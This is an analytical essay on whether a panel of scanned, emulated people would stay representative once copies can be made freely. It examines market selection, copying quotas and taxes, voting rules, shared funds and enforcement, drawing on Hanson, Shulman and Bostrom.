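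Shulman doubts that the Alices would accept being replaced, and thinks they might use politics or violence to stay alive. If they succeeded, the replacement would stop. But only clans that had already grown large would have enough members to resist, so their resistance would preserve an unequal distribution and not help the panel members who had already lost out.

### How many members would be the best at something

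In the hiring model, a member's clan keeps growing only if she is the best at some job. Suppose there are *J* equally common jobs and a person's ability at one tells you nothing about her ability at another. Each of the 1,000 members has a 0.999 chance of not being the best at any given job, so the expected number who are best at one or more is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999ᴶ)

With 1,000 jobs, that comes to about 632 members. With 300 jobs it is about 259.

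But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the lower rows of the table assume that each person's ability at a job is part general talent and part a knack for that job, both following bell curves. These figures are rough, and all three correlations are invented.

| Correlation between abilities at any two jobs | Members who win a job, out of 300 jobs | Members who win a job, out of 1,000 jobs |
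|---|---|---|
| 0 | 259 | 632 |
| 0.5 | about 90 | about 160 |
| 0.9 | about 15 | about 20 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the count of 20 survivors overstates the variety, because the best all-rounder would typically win around half of the jobs. Assuming that jobs are equally common also does this. If the sizes of 1,000 jobs followed Zipf's law, the largest would account for 13 percent of all work, and whoever was best at it would have at least that share.

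If 632 members survived and talent were unrelated to background, the survivors would still be a fairly good sample. A minority with ten members on the panel would almost certainly keep several of them. With 259 survivors, it would have about a 5 percent chance of losing all ten, and with 20 survivors, about an 82 percent chance. A panel reduced to 20 members would be about as representative as one that started with 20.

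Jobs also change over time. In a discussion under his post, Shulman grants that specialisation and the benefits of diverse thinking would create many niches, but says this wouldn't protect anyone from turnover within a niche. Suppose new methods repeatedly reshuffle who is best at each of 1,000 jobs, and employers never restart a template once its clan has died out. With unrelated abilities, 632 members remain after the first round, about 500 after the second and about 285 after the tenth, so the panel loses most of its members even though no one is better overall than anyone else.

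The saved states of the other 715 would presumably still exist, since storage is cheap. An employer could restart one if a new kind of job suited her, but she would be out of date, and somebody would have to pay for her training.

### Outsiders, improved lineages and stolen copies

Even 20 survivors might be an overestimate, because employers in both models can copy only panel members. In a free market, investors could scan other people too.

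If investors scanned more people at random, adding 1,000 scans would leave the panel with half of the jobs on average, and adding 9,000 would leave it with a tenth. But investors would look for talent. Suppose that ten million people, one in a thousand in a world of ten billion, were willing to be scanned, and that employers could identify the best of them at each job. The panel would get about one job in 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of job, the chance that no panel member was the best at any of them would be roughly nine in ten.

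Outsiders would also tend to be younger. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people in mid-career and later ones to be of young people, who learn more easily. The cost of scanning would be the main obstacle, and might keep outsiders away for a while. But an economy that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months, and could presumably afford many more scans.

A second route starts with people who have already been scanned. The mass trials that Shulman suggested for shaping character, in which each generation is copied from the best performers of the last, could also raise output. Experimenters could also alter the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

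Suppose that 1,000 differently trained copies vary in output with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The best would be about 16 percent more productive than the average copy, and five rounds of such gains would slightly more than double the lineage's output. At a thousand times human speed, five rounds of one subjective year each would take under two calendar days. The gains probably wouldn't keep compounding, since skills have ceilings and some of the measured difference would be luck. A panel member who doubled her output would also have to compete with outsiders who had gone through the same process from a better start.

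Shulman also describes a simpler method. An operator saves a worker's state when she is most alert, starts a copy from it for each short task, and deletes the copy before it tires. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It works only with people who are willing to be deleted or can be forced to submit, so panel members who refused would fall further behind.

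This route could make a panel unrepresentative without changing anyone's share. Shulman warns that if an alteration raised output but carried a risk of insanity or changed values, competition could push everyone to adopt it. All 1,000 clans might survive in equal numbers, each descended from the person chosen for the panel, yet no longer hold the values that had made those people representative.

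The third route is theft. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might have millions of copies working as slaves in hidden places. Shulman thinks the temptation to steal would be greater than with any software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger part of a business's costs. One stolen copy that doubled every month would outnumber its original 1,000-copy clan in ten months and match the original panel's million copies in twenty. Thieves would want the highest-earning workers, so theft would tend to push shares in the same direction as legal hiring, but nobody could count the stolen copies.

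### When markets select the fittest

All of this assumes that the market reliably rewards whoever is best. Economists have debated that assumption since at least 1950, mostly for firms and investors.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever their owners intended. A firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals, not make the largest possible profit. At least one lawyer in a closed panel of mediocre lawyers would therefore keep working, but all of them might lose their jobs once outsiders could enter.

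Alchian gave luck a large role. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and an onlooker might credit the leaders with remarkable skill. The largest clan after a year of copying might also owe its position to luck, especially if early customers attracted later ones.

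Later work has found that the argument holds in some economies and fails in others. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews models in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. If prices stay fixed and all firms have the same technology, the most profitable firms end up dominating. If prices respond to what firms produce, the ranking of firms by profit can change as some grow. Market shares may then never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

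The replicator model above has the same weakness, because it holds each clan's growth rate fixed. When Ana's copies enter contract review in large numbers, the price of a page falls and her clan's growth slows. Meanwhile, Ben's clan might be doing well in a less crowded trade. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of exactly which clans would win, but it doesn't make equal shares much more likely.

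Among investors, selection depends instead on patience and accurate beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley proved that only these two traits determine who keeps any wealth in the long run when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. This can fail in incomplete markets. If over-optimistic investors bid asset prices up far enough, people with accurate beliefs may sensibly spend more now, and their wealth eventually dwindles to nothing.

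A panel member could therefore lose every job and still keep her wealth if she had any to begin with, but most copies would have none. In Shulman's 2008 post, most of the profit from a better template goes to whoever paid for the scan, the training or the hardware, and workers without capital earn no more than subsistence.

Being first could also protect a less able clan. Hanson expected the first emulations to have experience and customers' trust. They would also have finished training that newcomers still had to pay for. Suppose Ben already reviews contracts at 10 cents a page, the lowest price that covers his $10 an hour of hardware. An outsider twice as fast would earn $20 an hour at that price, $10 more than his hardware costs. If his training costs $3 million, his backers would recover it after 300,000 hours of work, or 300 hours for each of 1,000 copies. An outsider only 3 percent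 faster than Ben would earn 30 cents an hour above his hardware costs and would need 10 million hours to recover the same amount.

Training costs would thus protect the world's best lawyer from the second-best far more than they would protect a typical panel member from either. Small or short-lived trades are the exception. If only 100,000 hours of contract review remained before the law changed, the faster outsider would recover only $1 million of the $3 million spent on his training, so no sensible investor would train him. Panel members might keep many small jobs of this kind, but those jobs would employ few copies.

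### A parallel from dairy farming

Something similar has already happened in dairy farming. Artificial insemination lets one bull father far more calves than he could by mating, so farmers everywhere can choose the same few sires. Penn State reports that three-quarters of Holsteins, the most common dairy breed, are now conceived this way.

*A limited number of Y chromosome lineages is present in North American Holsteins* (2015) traced the fathers of 62,897 bulls born between 1950 and 2013. All the bulls of the 2010s descended, father to son, from three bulls of the 1960s: Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation (51 percent), Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief (49 percent) and Penstate Ivanhoe Star (0.16 percent). The study attributes this to selective breeding combined with artificial insemination. *Ecuadorian Holstein-Friesian cattle paternal lineages* likewise found that male lines disappeared faster as artificial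 insemination and embryo transfer spread.

Competition over milk was only part of the reason for the collapse. According to the farming magazine Hoard's Dairyman, Ivanhoe Star's line shrank largely because he and his son carried two lethal genetic conditions, so breeders culled his descendants. The magazine also notes that many other bulls have contributed to the breed through their daughters. Counting only fathers and sons therefore exaggerates the loss of variety in cattle.

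But the breed as a whole has also lost much of its variety. *Effective population size* is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle populations* cites values of only 49 to 127 for Holsteins in several countries, and attributes them partly to the overuse of top bulls.

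Clans are more like the male lines than the breed as a whole. A Y chromosome passes from father to son with almost no mixing, as an emulated mind does from one copy to the next. If a panel member's clan dies out, no part of her survives in other clans, because she has no daughters to carry it there.

Some of the lost bull lines were worth recovering. Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, used frozen semen from a government gene bank to revive two male lines, producing seven bulls and eight heifers. Genetic tests of the bulls suggested that one generation was enough to bring the old lines up to the breed average for overall economic merit. But half of each calf's genes came from an elite modern mother, and crossbreeding could not improve an archived emulation of a lawyer in the same way.

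Breeders manage this problem with *optimum contribution selection*, a method from the late 1990s that chooses how many offspring each animal should have so that the herd improves as fast as possible while inbreeding stays below a set rate. The best bull still gets the most calves, but his close relatives get fewer than their merit alone would justify. *A fast Newton–Raphson based iterative algorithm for large scale optimal contribution selection* describes early simulations in which the method produced up to 60 percent more improvement than simply breeding from the top animals, at the same rate of inbreeding.

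Maintaining diversity can slow improvement at first. Pook, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, simulated 50 generations of a breeding programme. One version of optimum contribution selection ended with 4.5 percent more improvement and 26 percent less inbreeding than a programme that always bred from the highest-scoring animals. But it was up to 1.8 percent behind in the early generations and took about 25 generations to catch up, or around 60 years for dairy cattle. A milder version avoided the early loss but gained less in the end. The best combination of methods raised the final improvement by 5.1 percent and cut inbreeding by 37 percent, without falling behind in the first 20 generations.

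Pook and colleagues acknowledge that a breeding company that puts too much weight on diversity risks selling a worse product and going out of business. According to *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size*, a study of Spanish Holsteins, optimum contribution selection would need a coordinated policy among breeders and insemination companies.

Employers of emulations would have less reason to cooperate than breeders do. Cattle breeders eventually benefit from diversity because they can combine good genes from different lines, and because inbred animals are less healthy. Emulations don't interbreed, so hiring from a weaker clan wouldn't give an employer better workers later. The employer might want that clan available in case the work changed, but an archived copy would meet that need without anyone having to run it.

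## Limits on copying and what they would cost

Employers would have little reason to follow diversity rules like those of cattle breeders. So anyone who wanted a representative panel to last would probably need a *copying limit*, a rule that caps the number of running copies of a template, taxes them or requires a license for them.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains why goodwill would not be enough to preserve a particular kind of mind. A million people might all want it to survive, but each knows that one person's spending makes almost no difference, so they spend their money on other things and it disappears.

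### Equal quotas and caps

The strictest rule would give every template the same number of copies. With 1,000 templates, each one's copies would stay at 0.1 percent of the population however well they worked. Officials would have to ration computing time rather than the number of copies, because a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed can do as much work as a million at human speed.

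The loss of output depends on how far talent at one job carries over to others. On the earlier assumptions about productivity, the panel's best member produces about 2.1 times as much as its median member. If the same person is best at everything, equal quotas cut output to about half of what her copies alone would produce. If abilities at 1,000 equally common jobs are unrelated, employers could give each member a job that suits her and would lose only about 4 percent of output. If abilities at different jobs have a correlation of 0.5, they would lose about a fifth.

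Those rough figures compare quotas with free copying inside the panel. The world's best worker is about twice as productive as the panel's best, so if talent is general, a country with quotas might produce only a quarter as much per computer as one that lets employers copy anyone.

A cap on any clan's share is looser, because it limits the largest clans but does nothing for the smallest. Under a cap of 1 percent, 100 clans could fill every job and leave the other 900 members without work. The table assumes that the same people are best at every job, that employers fill the best clan's allowance first, and that talent is unrelated to background.

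| Cap on each clan's share | Clans needed to fill all jobs | Output, compared with copying only the best member | Chance that a minority with ten panel members loses them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 88% | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 71% | 35% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 66% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 49% | none |

A cheap cap therefore protects few minorities, and a cap that protects all of them is an equal quota.

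Neither rule controls what happens inside a clan. An employer who may run only a fixed number of Ana's copies can still make them all from her most obedient saved state.

### Taxing copies and paying the rest

In 1994 Hanson preferred to let people upload and copy freely. If voters insisted on intervening, he thought politicians should tax copies instead of forbidding them, and give the money to whoever would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than under free copying, but faster than with no emulations.

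He also argued against delay. Computers would keep improving while politicians held up scanning, so the first emulations would run faster and be cheaper to copy. They would have a bigger head start over later arrivals, and the change would come more suddenly.

Bostrom likewise prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, because people can still use the taxed technology where it brings the greatest return. But a tax sets the price of copying and leaves the market to determine each clan's share of the work. Suppose Ben reviews 100 pages an hour, a faster lawyer reviews 200, and each costs $10 an hour to run. A tax of $10 an hour on the faster lawyer makes them both cost 10 cents a page. At $9 she can still undercut him and take all the work, and at $11 he can undercut her. To set these taxes, officials would have to measure every clan's productivity at every job, and clans could lower their tax by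 deliberately doing badly when measured.

A simpler scheme would tax all working copies at the same rate and support members who can't find work. If a billion copies each paid a tax of 1 percent of their running costs, the revenue would cover the running costs of ten million idle copies, or 10,000 for each of 1,000 panel members. The payments would have to go to clans in fixed amounts. Bostrom points out that a programme that guaranteed every emulation an income and allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, even if the economy grew extraordinarily fast.

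Who counts as poor under such a scheme depends on whether one compares individual copies or whole clans. Hanson noted in 1994 that a tax on copies would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if one counts each copy separately. A member of a huge clan may earn bare subsistence even if her clan earns more in total than any other. Taking money from her to support an unemployed panel member looks fair only if the goal is equality between clans rather than individuals. Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations could provoke a revolt, and thought that integrating emulations into ordinary society was the best way to keep the peace.

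### A closed list, or a panel kept for public work

A ban on new templates would stop employers from replacing the panel with talented outsiders. It might also be the easiest limit to enforce, since brain scanners are much harder to hide than computers. But it wouldn't stop some panel members from outgrowing others.

Bostrom makes a similar objection to any plan that relies on keeping out unwanted types of mind. If the original population includes a few people who would copy themselves freely and give up leisure to compete, they will eventually dominate. People also change as they learn, and preventing that might require a static society that forbids experimentation. A closed list would also permanently exclude anyone born after the scans.

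The panel could instead stay out of the labour market and do only public work, such as judging disputes or advising on laws, while employers copied anyone else freely. Keeping one copy of each member would preserve the panel's composition at little cost.

The members of a panel kept for public work would, however, become a tiny part of the population. Bostrom writes that a group can be outcompeted either by dying out or by surviving as an ever smaller fraction of all minds with an ever smaller fraction of all wealth. The panel would accept the second outcome to avoid the first. Bostrom doubts that such survivors could protect their property from stronger competitors indefinitely, and the panel would also depend on those competitors for continued funding.

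### What Hanson and Hughes disagreed about

James Hughes, a bioethicist, wrote in a book that the forecast in Hanson's 1994 essay was a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected that he had been forecasting this future, not recommending it. Their emails from 2006 appear in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

Hanson argued that keeping wages well above the cost of hardware would mean preventing most emulations from existing, and that stopping selection would also require severe limits on how many copies each person could have. He wrote that these controls would be "far more Draconian than those in China today". He counted the missing lives as a loss because he thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living.

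Hughes replied that people who don't exist yet have no rights, and that the right to reproduce has to be balanced against other rights. He said that employers already prefer staff who work long hours and never organise, and that laws restrain these employers. He suggested a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule reserving 30 percent of each emulation's computing time for its own unpaid interests. He accepted that such rules would discourage copying, much as compulsory schooling gave parents less economic reason to have children.

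Hughes's rules would improve the lives of the emulations who existed. They would do less to produce a representative panel, because employers limited to 50 hours a week would still want the most productive emulations.

The more practical disagreement was about enforcement. Hanson imagined an emulation called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. Hardware for each costs $1 a year, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100. If John obeys the law, he pays $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation reasonably efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product needs. Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

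Hughes compared this with speeding. He broke the limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take too many police officers. With trackers in cars, enforcement would be cheap, and voters could decide whether they really wanted the law. He thought surveillance of computers might become affordable in the same way. He acknowledged, though, that democracies sometimes spend enormous sums on security and damage liberty in the process.

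Hanson's example exaggerates the temptation to break a rule that limits only clans' shares. John saves 99 percent because the legal wage is a hundred times the cost of hardware. If wages were already near subsistence, an employer would save about half by secretly running copies of someone twice as productive as his legal staff, and 3 percent by swapping Ben for Ana. It should therefore be easier to keep a panel's membership representative than to make its members rich. But saving half would still tempt many firms in a competitive market.

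Emulations might also make good inspectors. In the summary of his book, Hanson describes short-lived police copies that study private information and report only violations of the law. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest a similar inspector in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. They warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide, but they think society will have to regulate digital reproduction and monitor privately owned computers, partly because people could otherwise mass-produce minds to support any cause.

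At the end of the debate, Hanson said that enforcement would have to be global because employers would otherwise move to "free wage zones", and Hughes agreed.

### Countries that don't limit copying

Shulman argues that a country with strict rules would fall behind one without them. If economies double every few weeks, a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly give one country most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then abandon their own rules or be disarmed by the leading country. Bostrom similarly argues that regulating competition within one country only shifts it to competition between countries. Governments that saw this coming might give up their rules before anyone had overtaken them.

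Suppose two economies start at the same size. One allows free copying and doubles every month. The other has equal quotas and doubles every two months. After a year, the first has grown 4,096-fold and the second 64-fold, so the first is 64 times as large.

This example assumes that halving productivity halves growth. That is true if workers and hardware produce more hardware, a fixed fraction of output goes into expansion, and nothing wears out. Other assumptions give very different answers:

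| Effect of the copying limit | Doubling time with the limit | How much larger the free economy is after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output and growth both halve | 2 months | 64 times |
| Labour is half as productive, but output depends equally on labour and other inputs, so it falls 29% | 1.4 months | 11 times |
| Output halves, and replacing worn-out hardware takes 30% of what the free economy produces | 3.5 months | 380 times |
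| Output falls 4%, because talents at different jobs are unrelated | 1.04 months | 1.4 times |

In the third row, the free economy has 70 percent of its output left for growth, while the limited one has only 20 percent of that same amount. In the last row, a country could keep equal quotas for a year with barely noticeable effects. The case against limits in a single country therefore depends on how general talent is and how much of the economy runs on emulated labour, and no one can measure either yet.

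A haven's starting size also matters. A haven with 1 percent of the world economy that doubled every month would take about 13 months to match the rest of the economy if the rest doubled every two months. If the whole emulation era lasts only a year or two, as Hanson suggests, a very small haven might not grow large enough to matter before it ends.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively concludes that a country leading in AI could outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. Imitation would not slow a haven down much, because its rivals would already know how to copy the best workers and would have chosen not to.

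Trade would be a bigger obstacle for a haven. Forethought notes that no country can make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss of productivity, so a group of countries with copying limits could refuse to sell a haven chips or chipmaking equipment. This refusal would work best early on, before the haven's economy grew fast enough to recover quickly. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third. An economy that doubled every month would make up that loss in about seven weeks, provided it could rebuild the missing industries.

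If the countries kept trading, a firm that could not legally hire more of Ana's copies at home could send its contracts to a country that ran a million of them. Ben would keep his legal share of domestic emulations but still lose his customers. To protect his job, his government would have to restrict imported services as well as copying, which would add to the cost.

Some expensive restrictions survive international competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries regulate more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. But Assadi suspects that such choices are possible partly because people now live far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate bad policies. The rise of farming is a less encouraging precedent, because early farmers displaced foragers through larger populations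 despite being more malnourished and diseased.

According to Assadi, three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between several powers, or a large military advantage for defenders. Such an advantage would let a country keep its copying limit even as others outgrew it. Its panel would survive, but as a shrinking share of the world's population.

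### One authority, or inspectors nobody can bribe

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level. That agency can defeat any threat to its position and control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It could keep a limit on copying however much output it lost, because it would have no rival to overtake it.

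A singleton would also have nobody outside it to correct its mistakes. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and it might last forever if its surveillance was good enough. Bostrom suggests that a good one could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

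Rival powers might get some of the same benefits from Shulman's joint inspection teams, to which each power would contribute copies of someone it trusts. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code is public, watch the same sensory feeds and visit every territory covered by the treaty. Their messages would be public and too short to hide secret information, and the powers would regularly reset them to their saved states, so that inspectors who saw a military secret could not pass it to their own side.

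The resets would also keep inspectors loyal, since a copy that works for only a few hours has little time to start sympathising with smugglers or taking their money. But the resets would stop inspectors from learning on the job, and a smuggler who stole a copy could practise deceiving it as often as he liked.

Shulman thinks these methods could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Resetting preserves the saved state's loyalty, whether to a court or a dictator. Dictators now have to keep their soldiers, police and officials on their side, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that dictators with better control over their subordinates would be harder to overthrow. Reset copies of one devoted officer would never tire of their orders, and the dictator would not have to win over their successors.

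The powers would also have to trust the inspectors' software. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", artificial minds that two rivals build to enforce an agreement. If the rivals build one together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other can't find. The less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could check it, but the less skilled side might not be able to build one that is good enough. Emulated inspectors would avoid some of the design problem, because each side could start from a person it already trusted.

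A large force of inspectors would upset the balance it was supposed to protect. Shulman imagines up to one inspector for every resident. At that ratio, half of all emulations would be inspectors, copied from perhaps a handful of people. With one inspector for every hundred residents, inspectors would make up only about 1 percent of the population, but they would have to rely on spot checks. Drawing inspectors equally from all 1,000 panel members would keep the shares even, but some members would probably be corrupt or incompetent.

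### Several protectors instead of one

The philosopher Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, distrusts central solutions of this kind. He mainly worries about abuse, since whoever controls an emulation's hardware can alter or erase it. A government could license and monitor the people who create emulations and punish offenders, but he argues that if ordinary people can't be trusted with power over emulations, neither can the ordinary people who would staff the licensing agency. Interest groups might capture the licensing process, and several studies of child protection investigations have found no effect on children's wellbeing.

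He proposes competition instead. Emulations would pay private agencies to protect them and could switch if the service was poor. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each one is a potential customer, and might find hidden laboratories by tracking electricity use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

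Chomanski's proposal relies on emulations having money to spend and being free to leave. Workers on subsistence wages could buy little protection, although a large clan might negotiate for all its members. The proposal could also make a copying limit harder to keep, because the most productive clans would gain most from moving to a country that let them copy freely, and governments competing for tax revenue would want to attract them.

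The two approaches could be combined. Bostrom allows that a singleton might do very little beyond guaranteeing security and a few other background conditions, so a world authority could enforce the copying limit and let emulations choose their own protectors for everything else. The authority would still need access to every computer able to run an emulation, and Chomanski's doubts about who would staff it would still apply.

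## Votes and ownership when clans differ in size

Instead of limiting copying, organisers could let clans grow as large as employers want. The panel's members would become a small part of the population, but organisers could try to preserve the panel's say over the laws through special voting rules, ownership of the businesses that profit from copying, or both.

In a hypothetical case, the copies of a panel of 1,000 people now number a million. Ten clans have 90,000 copies each, which together make up 90 percent of the total, and the other 990 clans have about 101 each.

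### Counting votes

*Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post seeking suggestions for researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks what happens to "one person, one vote" once people can copy themselves. In the example, the result depends almost entirely on what earns a vote:

| Voting rule | Votes held by the ten large clans | Fewest clans that could form a majority |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per emulation | 90% | 6 |
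| Votes weighted by speed, if the large clans' copies run four times as fast on average | 97% | 6 |
| One vote per template | 1% | 501 |

Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation "works badly". An obvious problem is that a clan could win elections by copying its members. One of the ten large clans would need about 820,000 more copies to have a majority alone. Running those copies at human speed would nearly double the cost of running the whole population, but at a thousandth of human speed they would cost only as much as 820 ordinary workers. A minute's thought would then take each copy about 17 hours, which is fast enough for most elections.

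Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that ordinary democratic principles would give control of taxes, benefits and property law to whichever minds multiplied fastest. If humans could duplicate themselves, they argue, countries would change their constitutions to stop people from winning elections with "voting-clones". One possible change would require anyone who creates a copy to share their voting power with it. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* made the same suggestion and noted that the total number of votes would stay constant, so the balance of opinion would shift only when someone changed their mind.

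If each panel member started with one vote, this rule would amount to one vote per template. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for treating a clan as a unit. They think closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what they did last year. Hanson noted in 1994 that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. Copies who had diverged could each cast their own fraction of the vote, though officials would need a reliable record of every emulation's ancestry.

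One vote per template protects the panel very well but disadvantages nearly everyone else. A copy from a small clan would have about 890 times as much voting power as a copy from a large one. The 501 smallest clans, with 5 percent of all emulations, could tax the other 95 percent as heavily as they liked.

Another commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed giving copies full votes after a waiting period, once they had diverged from the original, and compared this to children waiting 18 years to vote. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week. The wait would still exclude copies made for a single task, but a patient clan could fill the electorate with its members almost as easily as it could without the wait.

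Bostrom and Shulman see changing "one person, one vote" as the alternative to regulating the creation of minds. They suggest that even with regulation, the political power of illegally made copies should be limited to reduce the incentive to make them. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* feared that this would lead either to a huge majority of copies without votes or to a hidden population that the government brutally suppressed.

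Weighting votes by speed would defeat the trick with slow voters, because 820,000 copies at a thousandth of human speed would have only 820 votes between them. Hanson considers this rule feasible but says it would require intrusive monitoring. Inspectors would need to know how fast each emulation was running, even on private computers, and emulations can change speed easily. The rule would also not help the panel. Another commenter on *Ideas wanted* observed that speed-weighted voting gives more power to the rich if money buys speed. Members who had lost their jobs would probably run slowly to save money, and so lose votes.

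Under either of the first two rules, politics would largely be bargaining among the ten large clans. Any six of them would have a majority, and there are 210 possible groups of six. If six agreed to tax the other four, those four could offer two of the winners a better deal and form a new majority, which would be just as easy to break up. Hanson expects that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics in emulation firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and constant policy changes, and that emulations may try many rules to curb them. The small clans would have some influence if the large ones split five against five, but they would have to vote together, which would be harder for 990 clans than for ten.

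A legislature could also have two houses, one with a vote per template and the other with a vote per emulation. Panel members could then block laws that hurt them, but the large clans could block redistribution of their earnings. The founders' rules would be very hard to change.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a group that expects to be outnumbered could instead protect itself by creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They also ask whether it is objectionable to design someone's preferences so that they will consent. Organisers of a panel probably couldn't design an emulation's preferences, so they would have to choose templates who already respected the panel. That would exclude many of the dissenters a varied panel is supposed to include.

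### Owning a share of the proceeds

Ownership could also protect panel members. If they, or the public, held shares in the businesses that profit from copying, they would gain as Ana's clan grew, even if her copies took their jobs.

Hanson argued in 1994 that most people who weren't copied could get richer if they held roughly the same mix of assets as everyone else, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and if a large enough part of emulations' wages went toward repaying those loans. The law would also have to let lenders protect themselves, for instance by refusing to lend to a copy if another member of its clan had deliberately defaulted. Hanson suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but worried that many wouldn't bother and would later demand that politicians rescue them. A public fund set up before copying began wouldn't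 depend on people planning ahead.

What such a fund owns matters a great deal. Close to subsistence, a share of what copies keep after paying for hardware is worth almost nothing, since each of Ana's copies kept at most 30 cents an hour. The owner of the computers still collects $10 an hour in rent for each copy. If a tenth of that rent is profit, a fund that owned 1 percent of the hardware for a billion emulations would receive $10 million an hour, enough to run a million idle copies, or 1,000 for each panel member.

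Equal holdings might not stay equal for long. In *Future Wealth Inequity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that personal wealth has a tail exponent of about 1.4 today and expects it to fall to about one among emulations. When he wrote, the richest person had about $75 billion, or 0.04 percent of the world's wealth. With an exponent of one, the richest person would have about 4 percent.

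Hanson's reasons concern lifespans and spending habits, and have little to do with talent. Human fortunes tend to break up because people die after roughly similar lifespans, spend more as they get richer, and leave their money to children with different habits. An emulation could live as long as it could pay for hardware, and its habits could stay the same throughout. Some emulations would spend their wealth on copies, while others would reinvest nearly all of it for what seemed to them like centuries.

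Suppose a fully reinvested holding doubles every month. Two panel members start with equal shares. One reinvests all his returns, and the other spends a tenth of hers. After a year she has less than half as much as he does. If she spends half her returns, she has one sixty-fourth as much. Neither has had bad luck or made a bad investment, and both are far richer than when they started.

The members could instead own the fund jointly and receive equal payments, with no right to sell their shares. This would keep them equal, but the fund's share of all capital might still fall. If it began with 10 percent and paid out a tenth of its returns, while everyone else reinvested everything, it would have about 4.6 percent after one year and 2.1 percent after two. Other investors would presumably spend something too, so the fund's share would probably fall more slowly. If the era of emulations lasted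 only a year or two, a well-run fund could remain a major owner throughout.

### Whether formal power would last

Voting and property rights protect people only if others respect those rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments respect citizens' rights partly because they need citizens. The paper is about humans displaced by AI, so applying its argument to small clans displaced by large ones is an analogy.

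States have needed their people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had to keep them reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI with today's *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states have less need to tax their citizens or listen to them, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Elections might continue in an AI-run economy, but politicians would have much less reason to care about voters.

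In the example, the ten large clans supply nine-tenths of the workforce and presumably most of the tax revenue, police and clerks. The government could survive a strike by all the other clans but not one by the large clans. One vote per template would therefore give 99 percent of the votes to the people the government needs least. They might then sell those votes. Hanson lists vote sales among the practices that emulations may adopt, and an unemployed panel member's thousandth of the legislature's votes would be valuable.

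A publicly owned fund might not solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state supports people who have lost their economic role, they become more dependent on it and it gains economic power over them. Panel members might expect their votes and the fund's money to protect each other, but both would rely on courts and police staffed mainly by the large clans. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar criticism of people who answer each part of the problem separately. States can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but the same loss of reliance on humans weakens all three at once.

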